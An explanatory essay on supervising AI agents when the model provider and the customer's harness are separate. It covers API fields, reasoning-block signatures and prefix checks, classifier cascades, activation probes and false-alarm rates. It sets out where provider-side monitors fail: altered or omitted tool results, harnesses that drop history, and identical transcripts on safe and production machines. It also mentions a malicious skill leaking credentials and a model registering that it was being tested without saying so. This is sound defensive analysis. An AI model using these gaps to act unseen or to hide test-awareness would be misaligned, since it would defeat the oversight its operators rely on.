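# Monitoring AI agents from the provider's side and from the customer's harness

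## How an AI agent is divided between the model provider and the customer

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. The model only produces text. The software, called the harness, turns parts of that text into actions and returns the results to the model. In much commercial use, a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI hosts the model and serves it through an API (application programming interface). The customer, which may be a bank or one person with a laptop, calls the API and runs the harness on its own machines. The provider's control ends roughly at the API boundary, where requests reach the provider and responses leave it.

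The split matters for safety because several well-known ways of supervising an agent assume that one organisation can both read what the agent does and stop it. A provider can read only part of what the agent does, and can stop it only before sending its response. How much supervision can the provider still enforce, and what would it need from the customer to enforce the rest?

### One turn of the loop

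Suppose a customer gives an agent a single tool, a shell (a program that executes typed commands), and asks it to free disk space. The harness sends the provider a request containing instructions for the model, the conversation so far, and a definition of each available tool. The model's response contains a tool call, a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. Here the first call would probably be `df -h`, which lists how full each disk is. The harness controls whether the command runs. If it runs, the harness sends the output back in a new request as a tool result. The model then produces another response, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call.

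Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the application specifies which operations exist, the model determines when to call them, and the application's own code runs most tools. The model receives a tool's description and its reported result, but never the code behind it. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the API is stateless, so the harness resends the conversation with every request. The harness therefore also controls the model's memory of the task, since the model has access to an earlier tool result only if the harness includes it.

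After a few round trips, the model has located a large directory and returns `rm -rf /data/builds`, a command that deletes the directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The command is only text until the harness runs it. The harness may run it in a disposable container, an isolated environment that the customer deletes after the task, in which case the worst outcome is a failed job. Or it may run it on a production server where `/data/builds` holds the only copy of the software a company ships. The command can be identical in both cases, and the provider may have no way to tell where it will run.

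*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system ends up exercising. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places that permission with the harness, which determines the conditions under which a proposed action changes anything. The customer writes those conditions. For example, the sample code in Anthropic's shell documentation allows nine commands, mostly for reading and searching files. The list doesn't include `df` or `rm`, so a customer who wants an agent to free disk space has to write a looser rule.

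Running the command in a container does not prevent the deletion if the customer has attached the company's storage to that container, even when the sandbox works as intended. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) separates sandboxing (the technical boundary around a process) from permissions (what the process may do inside that boundary without approval) because each can fail independently of the other.

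### What "harness" means

Software testers used "harness" for the scripts that run code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for suites that run a model through benchmark tasks and score it (de Macedo, 2026, *What makes a harness a harness*). An agent harness takes part in the model's work, rather than measuring it from outside as an evaluation harness does.

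"Scaffold" is the other common name for the harness, though usage differs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The glossary also notes a broader usage, in which "harness" means everything in the agent except the model. Gertler and colleagues prefer the broader usage because, they argue, a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents, so the two don't stay separate in practice.

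The broad sense of "harness" suits the present question better. Below, "harness" and its synonym "scaffold" mean all the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Some definitions are narrower. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes constraints and observability among the things a harness provides, and de Macedo requires at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model obeys. A bare loop that runs every command it receives would fail de Macedo's requirement, but it counts as a harness here because it is probably the kind most worth a provider's concern.

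A model's behaviour changes with the harness it runs in, sometimes by a lot. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Mobile, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so that is one success against six and the exact ratio shouldn't be given much weight, but on an older benchmark GPT-4 went from 2.7% under an early harness to 28.3% under an optimised one. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI evaluation in which its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research baseline. This is one developer's result on one evaluation, but it gives a provider good reason to doubt that a model it tested in its own harness will behave the same way in a customer's.

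### Four measures designed for a single owner

Researchers have proposed several ways to get useful work from a model they do not fully trust, and four recur throughout this subject. In trusted monitoring, the agent's output is reviewed by a model or classifier whose operator trusts it more than the agent. Action blocking stops a proposed action before it takes effect. Resampling discards a suspicious output and draws another from the same model. Deferral hands a step to a more trusted, usually less capable model.

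They belong to a line of work called AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if its training has failed and it is working against its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version. It proposes treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, as a security team would treat an employee who might be stealing, and using monitoring and access control as a second line of defence behind training.

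Researchers first conceived all four measures for a developer that runs both the model and the harness, such as an AI company whose agents work on its own code. Such a developer's monitor can look inside `/data/builds` before giving a verdict on the `rm -rf` command, and its harness can hold the command for an hour while an engineer reads the log. If the developer chooses to resample or defer instead, it knows that the first command never ran, because it controls which commands run.

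A provider that sells API access can do only part of this. It can withhold or replace a tool call because it still handles its own model's text. It can't inspect the directory, pause the server during an investigation, or recall the command after sending the response. Whether a measure can be used from the provider's side depends on how much of it operates on text and how much on the machine where the action runs.

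### Whose side the customer is on

A provider has two reasons to watch an agent, misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment is when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For an agent sold through an API, the case of interest is a model that acts against the customer's wishes.

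The same `rm -rf` can occur in either case. In the misuse case, someone has broken into another company's server and uses the agent to wipe it. The adversary runs the harness, so any monitor inside it is worthless to the provider, because the adversary can switch it off or never install it. A stolen API key creates the same problem, since the thief uses his own harness and the legitimate customer's checks never run. The provider therefore has to rely on its own measures against misuse.

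In the misalignment case, the customer really wants disk space freed, and the model deletes something it has grounds to know the customer wants kept. The customer is the victim here and shares the provider's interest in a monitor that works. The customer's monitor is also better placed than the provider's, because it runs next to the files. The provider could reasonably rely on that monitor, ask for its findings, or supply its software. How far the provider can rely on it is less clear, because even a customer who wants the monitor to work may be careless, fail to set it up properly, or be too busy to read its alerts.

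A third possibility is that the model misjudges which directory is safe to delete. Shah and colleagues classify this as a mistake and leave it out of their paper's scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle it. In terms of trust, a mistake resembles misalignment because the customer and the provider both want to prevent it.

The provider will have trouble telling these cases apart, because a deletion command does not reveal the intent behind it. Shah and colleagues also warn that the categories can mix, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a malicious person to help it. A provider that trusts its customers' monitors is therefore assuming that its customers are well-intentioned. That is probably true of the great majority, but not of the ones who pose the greatest risk of misuse.

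*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar limit in the context of regulation. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, fifteen of which rely on technology already in commercial production. But those fifteen are ready only if the deployer (the party that puts the model into service) cooperates and users have low to medium capability. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, with a second rater checking seven of the twenty. The paper's division of roles is still useful: developer, deployer or integrator, end user, and fine-tuner or scaffold-builder. A customer with its own harness integrates the model, builds the scaffold, and is often the end user too, so a single uncooperative party can hold three of the four roles.

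### Three ways to reach a model

How much a provider can do also depends on who wrote the harness and who is at the API boundary. Three arrangements cover most commercial use.

| Arrangement | Who writes the harness | Where tool calls run | Who receives the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-built harness | The provider; the customer configures it | The customer's machine or a cloud environment | The provider |
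| Customer-built harness on the provider's API | The customer | The customer's machines, apart from tools the provider hosts | The provider |
| Access through a cloud reseller | The customer or the cloud company | The customer's machines or the cloud company's containers | The cloud company |

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are provider-built harnesses. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The provider does not always run the harness it writes. In a local session, the provider's code runs on the customer's machine, where the customer sets rules for which tool calls to allow and can attach hooks, small programs that run at fixed points such as just before a tool call. In a cloud session, the harness runs by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, though an organisation can supply its own. Even when the customer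 runs the harness, the provider influences monitoring by choosing the defaults. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode that uses trusted monitoring, in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user.

A business that rents a finished agent controls neither its model nor its harness, so it may not see everything the agent does. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, proposes that vendors offer hooks before each tool call so that the customer's own policy service can evaluate the action first.

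The provider has the least information about an agent's execution when the customer builds the harness, which is common. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that users define and run in their own code. Some harnesses accept models from any provider, as Hugging Face notes, so a customer could send different steps of one task to different companies.

Providers can take back part of the execution by hosting tools. OpenAI presents its hosted container as a way to spare developers the work of building an execution environment, but a side effect is that OpenAI runs the commands. With OpenAI's shell tool, a field in the request determines whether the same type of call runs in a container that OpenAI manages, which has no outbound network access by default, or in the customer's own runtime. The hosted container is little help with the disk-space job because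 it has its own filesystem, and deleting files there frees no space on the customer's server. Work that has to touch the customer's systems therefore tends to run on the customer's side.

Cloud resellers add another company between the model's developer and the customer. Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the ways to access its shell tool. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* describes the same choice of hosted or local execution, except that Azure manages the container instead of OpenAI. The cloud company may also supply the harness. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares AgentCore Harness, which Amazon manages, with a harness that a team assembles and operates itself. When the cloud company hosts the model, it takes the provider's role at the boundary with the customer, and the company that trained the model is one step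 further removed. The two companies then have to agree on who reviews traffic and who can cut off a customer.

Models with downloadable weights leave no provider at the boundary at all, because whoever runs the harness can run the model too.

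## What the provider sees in API traffic and what it cannot see

When the model proposes `rm -rf /data/builds`, the provider has a fairly full record of the task: the customer's instructions, the available tools, every earlier command, and the output the harness reported for each. But the customer's software wrote or could have rewritten most of that record, and the provider can confirm only a small part of it.

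### The request and the response, field by field

Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists the fields of a current request. For the disk-space job, `system` would hold the standing instructions (the system prompt), `tools` would hold the shell's name, description and input format, and `messages` would hold the conversation so far, including tool results. Each tool result contains the ID of the tool call it answers and content that the harness fills in.

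The provider relies on the customer's description for all of this. A system prompt may state that the agent works in a disposable container when it doesn't. Most customers have no reason to lie, since a false description makes their own agent work worse, but a prompt written for a test environment can easily be left unchanged when the agent moves to production.

The provider can't assume that the assistant messages in a request's history are what the model wrote. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, customers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. So a message in which the model appears to confirm that a backup exists doesn't prove that the model checked. A beta feature called message threads partly solves this problem by having the API keep the conversation while the harness sends only new messages. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so an agent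 that waits an hour for a person's approval would lose it.

The provider also relies mostly on the customer to identify users. The API credential shows which account a request belongs to, but not who is using the credential. The customer can optionally add a `user_id`, an opaque string that Anthropic may use to help detect abuse, and a header that attributes the request to a user profile when the customer acts for someone else. A company with 10,000 users could send a different `user_id` for each of them, the same one for all, or none.

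The provider generates the response, including a stop reason that records why the model stopped. If a safety classifier declines the request, the stop reason is "refusal" and another field can name the policy area, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes.

| Item | Who supplies it | What the provider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| API credential | The provider issues it; the customer sends it | The account, but not the person using it |
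| End-user identifiers | The customer, if at all | Almost nothing about the person behind them |
| System prompt | The customer | The text that the model received |
| Definitions of the customer's own tools | The customer | The description, but not the code behind it |
| Earlier assistant messages | The provider's model, another model or the customer | The origin of reasoning blocks; on some models, whether the text before them has changed |
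| Tool results | The harness | Which tool call each one claims to answer |
| New reasoning, text and tool calls | The provider's model | The exact content at the moment of sending |
| Model name, stop reason, token counts | The provider | All of it |

### What only the provider has

The customer never receives the model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a response contains either a summary written by a different model or, by default on current models, an empty field. The API may also decline requests for the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. The provider can therefore use evidence that the customer lacks. For example, if the model reasoned that nobody had mentioned a backup and went ahead with a deletion anyway, the customer couldn't tell that from the command alone. It is uncertain how faithfully the reasoning reflects why the model acted, but it is probably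 the most informative text in the exchange.

The provider also has the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, which some output classifiers use.

The provider also handles traffic from many accounts, and some kinds of misuse are visible only at that scale. Anthropic has described campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities into other models. It reports that new accounts have the highest concentration of such abuse, which no single customer could have worked out. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that one agent moving money or data quickly between organisations may be harmless, but a vast number doing the same thing would overload a system. How far back a provider can compare traffic depends on what data it has agreed to retain.

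### Reasoning blocks that the provider can check

Reasoning blocks are the one part of the returned history whose origin the provider can verify. Each block has a `signature` field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness can't read this copy, but it has to send the block back unchanged while the model is still working through tool calls. The server decrypts the copy, verifies that Claude generated it, and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context. If the harness adds its own text to an empty reasoning field, the server ignores that text.

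For newer models, the API runs a second test, the prefix check. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, the API ties each block to the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. Suppose the model lists the contents of `/data/builds`, reasons that the files are temporary, and proposes deleting them. If the harness later alters that listing in the history, the reasoning no longer matches what precedes it. The API then either rejects the request or drops the reasoning and continues, depending on a setting the customer controls. If the API drops any blocks, the response identifies them.

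Anthropic built this check for a different purpose, which its help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes as defending against distillation (the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another model). Many legitimate harnesses also fail the check because they shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. The provider can therefore infer from a mismatch that the history changed, but very little about why.

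The larger limit is that the check only compares a conversation with its own past. If the harness reports a false directory listing the first time, the model reasons from it, and the check then protects the false listing just as it would a true one. The check does not constrain the newest tool result, because no later reasoning is attached to it. That result matters most for monitoring because it is the only report on what the last command did.

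Coverage is also uneven. The prefix check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, found that enforcement for Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. OpenRouter also notes that a harness never causes a mismatch if it replaces the whole history with one summary message. It sends back no reasoning blocks, so the provider has nothing to compare and must again trust the customer's account.

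### What never reaches the provider

After the provider sends the deletion command, the harness might run it, ask a person for approval and be refused, or change the path before running it. The provider learns which of these happened only if the harness reports it. It also doesn't learn which machine ran the command or what happened elsewhere as a result, such as a release that fails the next morning because its files were deleted.

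The harness can also act before the model is involved. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, a Datadog report by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a malicious skill (a package of instructions and commands that extends an agent) found in the wild for Claude Code. In a controlled test, the skill's commands sent a login credential to an attacker while the harness was still preparing the prompt. The model then refused to run the skill, but the credential had already been sent. A monitor at the API boundary would have recorded a correct refusal and no incident. Datadog sells monitoring software for agents, so it has an interest in concluding that customers need more telemetry, but the order of events in the test supports that conclusion.

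The provider also can't see work that the customer sends to other companies' models. Levine and colleagues report that over 70% of organisations use three or more models. That figure is for whole organisations, so it doesn't show how often a single task is split between models, but the API allows this. A harness can insert a turn from another company's model as ordinary text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. If the harness leaves out the other model's turns, the provider has an incomplete transcript that looks complete.

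Chan and colleagues define visibility into AI agents as information about where, why, how and by whom the agents are used. They propose identifiers attached to agents' outputs, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and they assign much of this work to deployers because deployers already see the system's inputs and outputs. They also count a company that serves only the underlying model as a deployer, because many agent frameworks are built around such a model. A provider that runs the whole agent generally does see its inputs and outputs. When the customer builds the harness, the provider's logs show part of how the agent is used and, at the account level, part of who uses it. They show where and why it is used only as far as the customer describes this.

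Chan and colleagues note that a user might combine systems from several deployers, none of which seems significant enough on its own to monitor. They also give tool providers a role, since a bank, for example, receives the transfer request even though it knows nothing about the conversation behind it.

### One transcript, two machines

A company wants to clear space on a production server, so it first tests the job in a disposable container built from a copy of that server. The test and the real run use the same instructions, tool and directory names. In both, the harness returns the same listing of `/data/builds`, and the model proposes the same deletion. The deletion is harmless in the container, but on the server it destroys the company's only copy of its software.

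A monitor at the API boundary bases its verdict on the transcript alone. If two deletions produce identical transcripts, the monitor either allows both or blocks both. A better classifier can't distinguish them, because the difference between them isn't in its input. Adding randomness only gives both the same chance of being blocked.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a general version of this argument. Let H be the set of event histories that can occur in a deployment. For a history τ, let obs(τ) be the part that reaches the monitor and b(τ) the correct answer to the question the monitor has to settle, here whether the next action is safe. Ferrando calls the observation sufficient if, for every τ and τ′ in H,

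obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor that always gives the correct answer exists if and only if all histories that look alike to it share one correct answer. The condition is necessary because equal inputs produce equal outputs, so the monitor must give the same answer for histories that look alike. It is sufficient because the monitor can return the answer they share. The container and the server violate the condition, since they look the same to the monitor (obs is equal) but have different correct answers (b differs).

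A provider can examine the model's full reasoning and activations as well as the transcript, but the model computes both from the text it receives, its fixed weights and some randomness in sampling. They may show an intent to do damage or a belief that the model is in a container, but they can't contain a fact about the machine that never reached the model. Agents have been wrong about their surroundings in some of the incidents discussed later. Account history provides some further evidence. If a customer's last hundred deletions all turned out to be in test environments, the next one probably is too, though it may not be.

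The odds still matter, because a provider can act on them. Let p be the share of runs with this transcript in which the deletion does serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of blocking a harmless job. Blocking reduces expected cost when

p > C / (C + H).

If a blocked job costs $50 and a lost directory costs $500,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold for blocking is about 1 in 10,000. A provider following this rule might block nearly 10,000 legitimate jobs for each disaster it prevents, which customers would presumably not tolerate for long. A monitor inside the harness can look up which machine it is on instead of relying on an estimate. Ferrando notes that rejecting every ambiguous request avoids letting an unsafe one through, but may also reject safe ones and does not help the monitor tell them apart.

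### Reference monitors and enforceable policies

In a 1972 computer security planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use resources such as files. An implementation had to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

A provider's filter on its own responses largely meets this standard as long as the protected resource is the response. The filter runs on the provider's machines, where the customer cannot alter it, and the provider can pass every response through it. The requirement for thorough analysis is harder to meet. A rule that matches an exact string is simple enough to analyze fully, but for a large neural classifier the provider has only measured error rates, not a proof that it works correctly.

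If the protected resource is `/data/builds`, the provider's filter can miss deletions. An employee can type a delete command by hand, or another company's model can propose one, and neither command passes through the provider. The server's operating system handles deletions from every program on the machine.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose violations each happen at a definite point and can't be undone by anything later. "No response contains this string" and "nobody deletes the production build directory" are both safety properties. The theory allows a monitor to enforce the rule about deletion, but that monitor must be able to watch and stop the server's steps, whereas the provider's monitor watches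 a sequence of API responses.

Ferrando gives the conditions under which blocking does prevent unsafe effects in an agent:

- Every effect passes through an installed checkpoint.
- Checks and effects happen in order, so each check uses the true record of what has already taken place.
- The checkpoint rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the checkpoint, really does stop the action.

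A provider can't meet the first condition, because the harness runs its own commands and may use other models. It meets the second only as far as the tool results are accurate and complete. The problem of the two machines makes the third hard to meet. The provider can meet the last condition for tool calls from its own model, because a call it withholds never reaches the harness.

The provider can guarantee that a given string never left its API, but the corresponding event may still have happened. A command in the provider's logs may also never have run. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects for this reason, and the provider's logs of tool calls record attempts. A provider that counted dangerous tool calls as incidents would overstate the harm done by the customers with the best safeguards, whose harnesses block such calls.

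The distinction also affects what a provider should do after it catches a forbidden attempt. Ferrando points out that a monitor that treats one such attempt as a permanent violation will reject later requests that are safe. Stopping the whole task may be the right policy, but the later rejections are then not evidence about whether those requests were safe.

### Do tool results fill the gap?

The provider usually finds out what happened after a tool call, because the harness sends the result in the next request. An honest customer has good reason to return real output, since an agent can't do useful work on false information. "Permission denied" shows that a command failed, and a second `df -h` shows whether a command freed any space. Output also reveals details of the environment. For example, `df` typically lists the main filesystem as `overlay` inside a Docker container. Two runs on different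 machines will seldom produce identical transcripts.

However, these clues are weaker than they look, because many companies run production services in containers, so `overlay` doesn't show that an environment is disposable. The example command also supports the objection poorly, because `rm -rf` prints nothing whether it succeeds or the directory doesn't exist. An empty result could mean a harmless deletion in a container, the loss of the company's only copy, or no deletion at all.

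Some tool results never reach the provider. Anthropic describes returning them as optional, and a harness can end a task after the last tool call without sending another request. Other results arrive shortened to save space. In cases of misuse, the adversary writes the results and can falsify them.

Even an honest report comes from the harness that carried out the action, often with no separate check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear evidence of monitoring traces in 37, but of a validator independent of the agent in only 4. Private practice may be better, since the review covers what developers make public, but it suggests that providers should expect logs of the harness's actions more often than independent checks of the outcome.

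Timing limits the objection most. The provider sees the result of a deletion after it has happened, when it is too late to block. The provider can still refuse to answer the next request. This does little against a single irreversible command, but it helps much more when the harm takes many steps, because a revealing result from the eleventh step can be grounds for withholding the twelfth.

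## Checking each output and withholding it at the API

A provider can carry out trusted monitoring and action blocking alone, at least on text. A classifier scores what the model reads and writes, and the provider withholds what the classifier flags. If the provider removes a command such as `rm -rf /data/builds` before the response leaves the API, the customer's harness cannot recover it.

### Checks before and during a response

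Anthropic's first published design, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one classifier to score the request and another to score the response as the model writes it, so the provider can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples built from a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and what to forbid. When a new threat appears, the company can change the description and retrain the classifiers.

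The second classifier did not receive the request, and some responses look harmless without it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tested an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It scores the request, then each new batch of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) together with the preceding conversation. Testers who tried to defeat the system found serious failures about half as often per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers, although the new rate is based on only two failures in 226,000 attempts.

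Much of what an agent sends to the model is tool results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. An agent that opens a security log full of malware names could therefore trigger a refusal even if the customer typed nothing suspicious.

### Holding back a complete tool call

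Many applications stream responses, so the provider sends each piece as the model produces it. If a classifier flags dangerous laboratory instructions halfway through, the user already has the first half. A partial tool call is much less useful, because the harness normally needs the complete arguments before it can run the tool.

One response can contain several tool calls, and the provider may have delivered the first in full before it stops the rest. The provider can then only ask the customer not to act on the delivered call. Anthropic tells customers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it. For a mid-stream switch to another model, it also tells them to continue the conversation without anything the first model left unfinished, including tool calls meant for the customer's harness. But a harness that runs each call as soon as it arrives may already have acted.

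The provider could close this gap by holding every response that contains a tool call until the last check passes. This would add little delay. Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second, the classifier keeps pace, and the verdict on the final batch takes another 0.3 seconds (these figures are invented). A tool call that writes a 4,000-token file would reach the harness in full after 50 seconds with ordinary streaming and after 50.3 seconds with holding. Over a job of 200 turns, the checks would add one minute.

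A person watching the screen would notice a bigger difference, because the code would appear all at once after 50 seconds with no output. That matters in a code editor but hardly matters for an agent that runs overnight. The calculation also depends on the classifier being fast. If a large model needed ten seconds to review each response, the same job would take an extra 33 minutes.

Customers can already choose not to stream. They then receive nothing until the response is complete, which gives the provider time to check all of it before delivery.

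### What the harness receives after a refusal

Suppose an agent is examining a suspicious program for a customer, and Anthropic's cyber classifier flags the request. The API returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with `stop_reason` set to "refusal". If the classifier acted before the model produced any output, the content is empty. The `stop_details` field gives the policy category and a human-readable explanation. The explanation's wording can change, so software shouldn't depend on it.

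Because the status code indicates success, a harness that looks only for errors will miss the refusal. Worse, a very simple harness that loops until a response contains no tool call will stop at an empty response and may report the job as finished.

The categories and charges, as of September 2026, are as follows.

| Category | What it covers | Charge if the refusal comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
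| `cyber` | Possible cyber harm, such as malware development | None |
| `bio` | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Normal rates |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Normal rates |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Normal rates |
| `general_harms` | Other parts of the usage policy | None |
| No category (null) | Refusals that match no named category | None |

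Anthropic charges for some refused requests so that large-scale attempts to defeat its safeguards are more expensive, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. It has no such charge for `cyber`, which suggests that it expects to refuse a fair number of legitimate cyber requests. The charges can matter for agents because the harness resends the conversation with each request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported a launch price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a refused request with 200,000 tokens of history would cost $2 before any caching discount. If the refusal arrives mid-stream, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already sent, whatever the category. Every refusal also counts against the customer's rate limits.

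According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling customers, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After heavy criticism, it switched within days to openly handing such requests to a weaker model. The original plan would have been especially awkward for agents, because a customer whose agent began to fail could not have known whether a safeguard or a fault was the cause. After a visible refusal, the harness can at least stop cleanly, or switch to a fallback model if the customer has set one up.

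### Cost and false refusals

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2025 design increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Their exchange classifier was more robust than their version of the older pair of classifiers but used about 50% more compute.

They reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. Since the first check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can afford many false alarms. In the final version, the first check is a small calculation on the model's own activations. The second check uses a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

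final score = 0.55 × first score + 0.45 × second score.

Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, so the classifiers scored live requests but did not affect what users received. The first check sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power. If the older design's 23% overhead is a fair baseline, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model.

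The improvement in false refusals was probably smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. In the paper's comparison, a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier, which uses more computing power, refused 0.038%. The cascade mainly saved computing power without a large rise in refusals. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, though harmful requests are presumably a small part of it.

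Measuring what a classifier misses is harder, because nobody has a list of the harmful requests in live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to test their system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious failure, and no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the older system's failure rate, the expected number of serious failures was between three and four. If the attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the newer system is probably better, but it is uncertain by how much.

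These results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's launch classifiers also covered cybersecurity and distillation, with stricter settings, and Help Net Security reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Sessions and single requests are easy to confuse here. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, independently each time, the chance that it interrupts a session of 100 requests at least once is

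1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%.

A refusal rate too low for someone asking occasional questions to notice can therefore disrupt about one in twenty long agent jobs. In practice, refusals also come in clusters, because the text that triggered the first one usually stays in the conversation.

### Monitors that read internal activity

The first check in the cascade is a linear probe, which looks for a pattern in the model's activations at each token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

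p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed ψ to write its response, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

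The probe is hard to train, as is any check on unfinished output, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token. If a harmful response and a harmless one share the same innocent opening, a naive training method would train the probe to treat that opening as partly suspicious. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

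A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward truthful or readable text, though, so an explanation can sound plausible and be wrong.

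Providers have a growing reason to want such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they are better suited to adding evidence to a decision, as the probe does in the cascade, than to blocking an agent's actions on their own.

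Because only the provider has the activations, these monitors are probably the clearest case in which it is better placed than the customer.

### Ten harmful turns in ten million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million turns a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier detects 90% of harmful turns and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful turns but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

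In general, if a share π of turns is harmful, the classifier detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When only one turn in a million is harmful (π), the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, f. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would catch one more harmful turn a day but wouldn't reduce the 10,000 false alarms.

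A second check on the flagged turns helps far more. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | about 8.6 | about 100 | about 8% |

With the second check, the provider loses fewer than one catch every two days and removes 99% of the false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, the first check alone would create about 830 hours of review a day, enough work for more than 100 full-time reviewers. Adding the second check cuts that to about nine hours a day.

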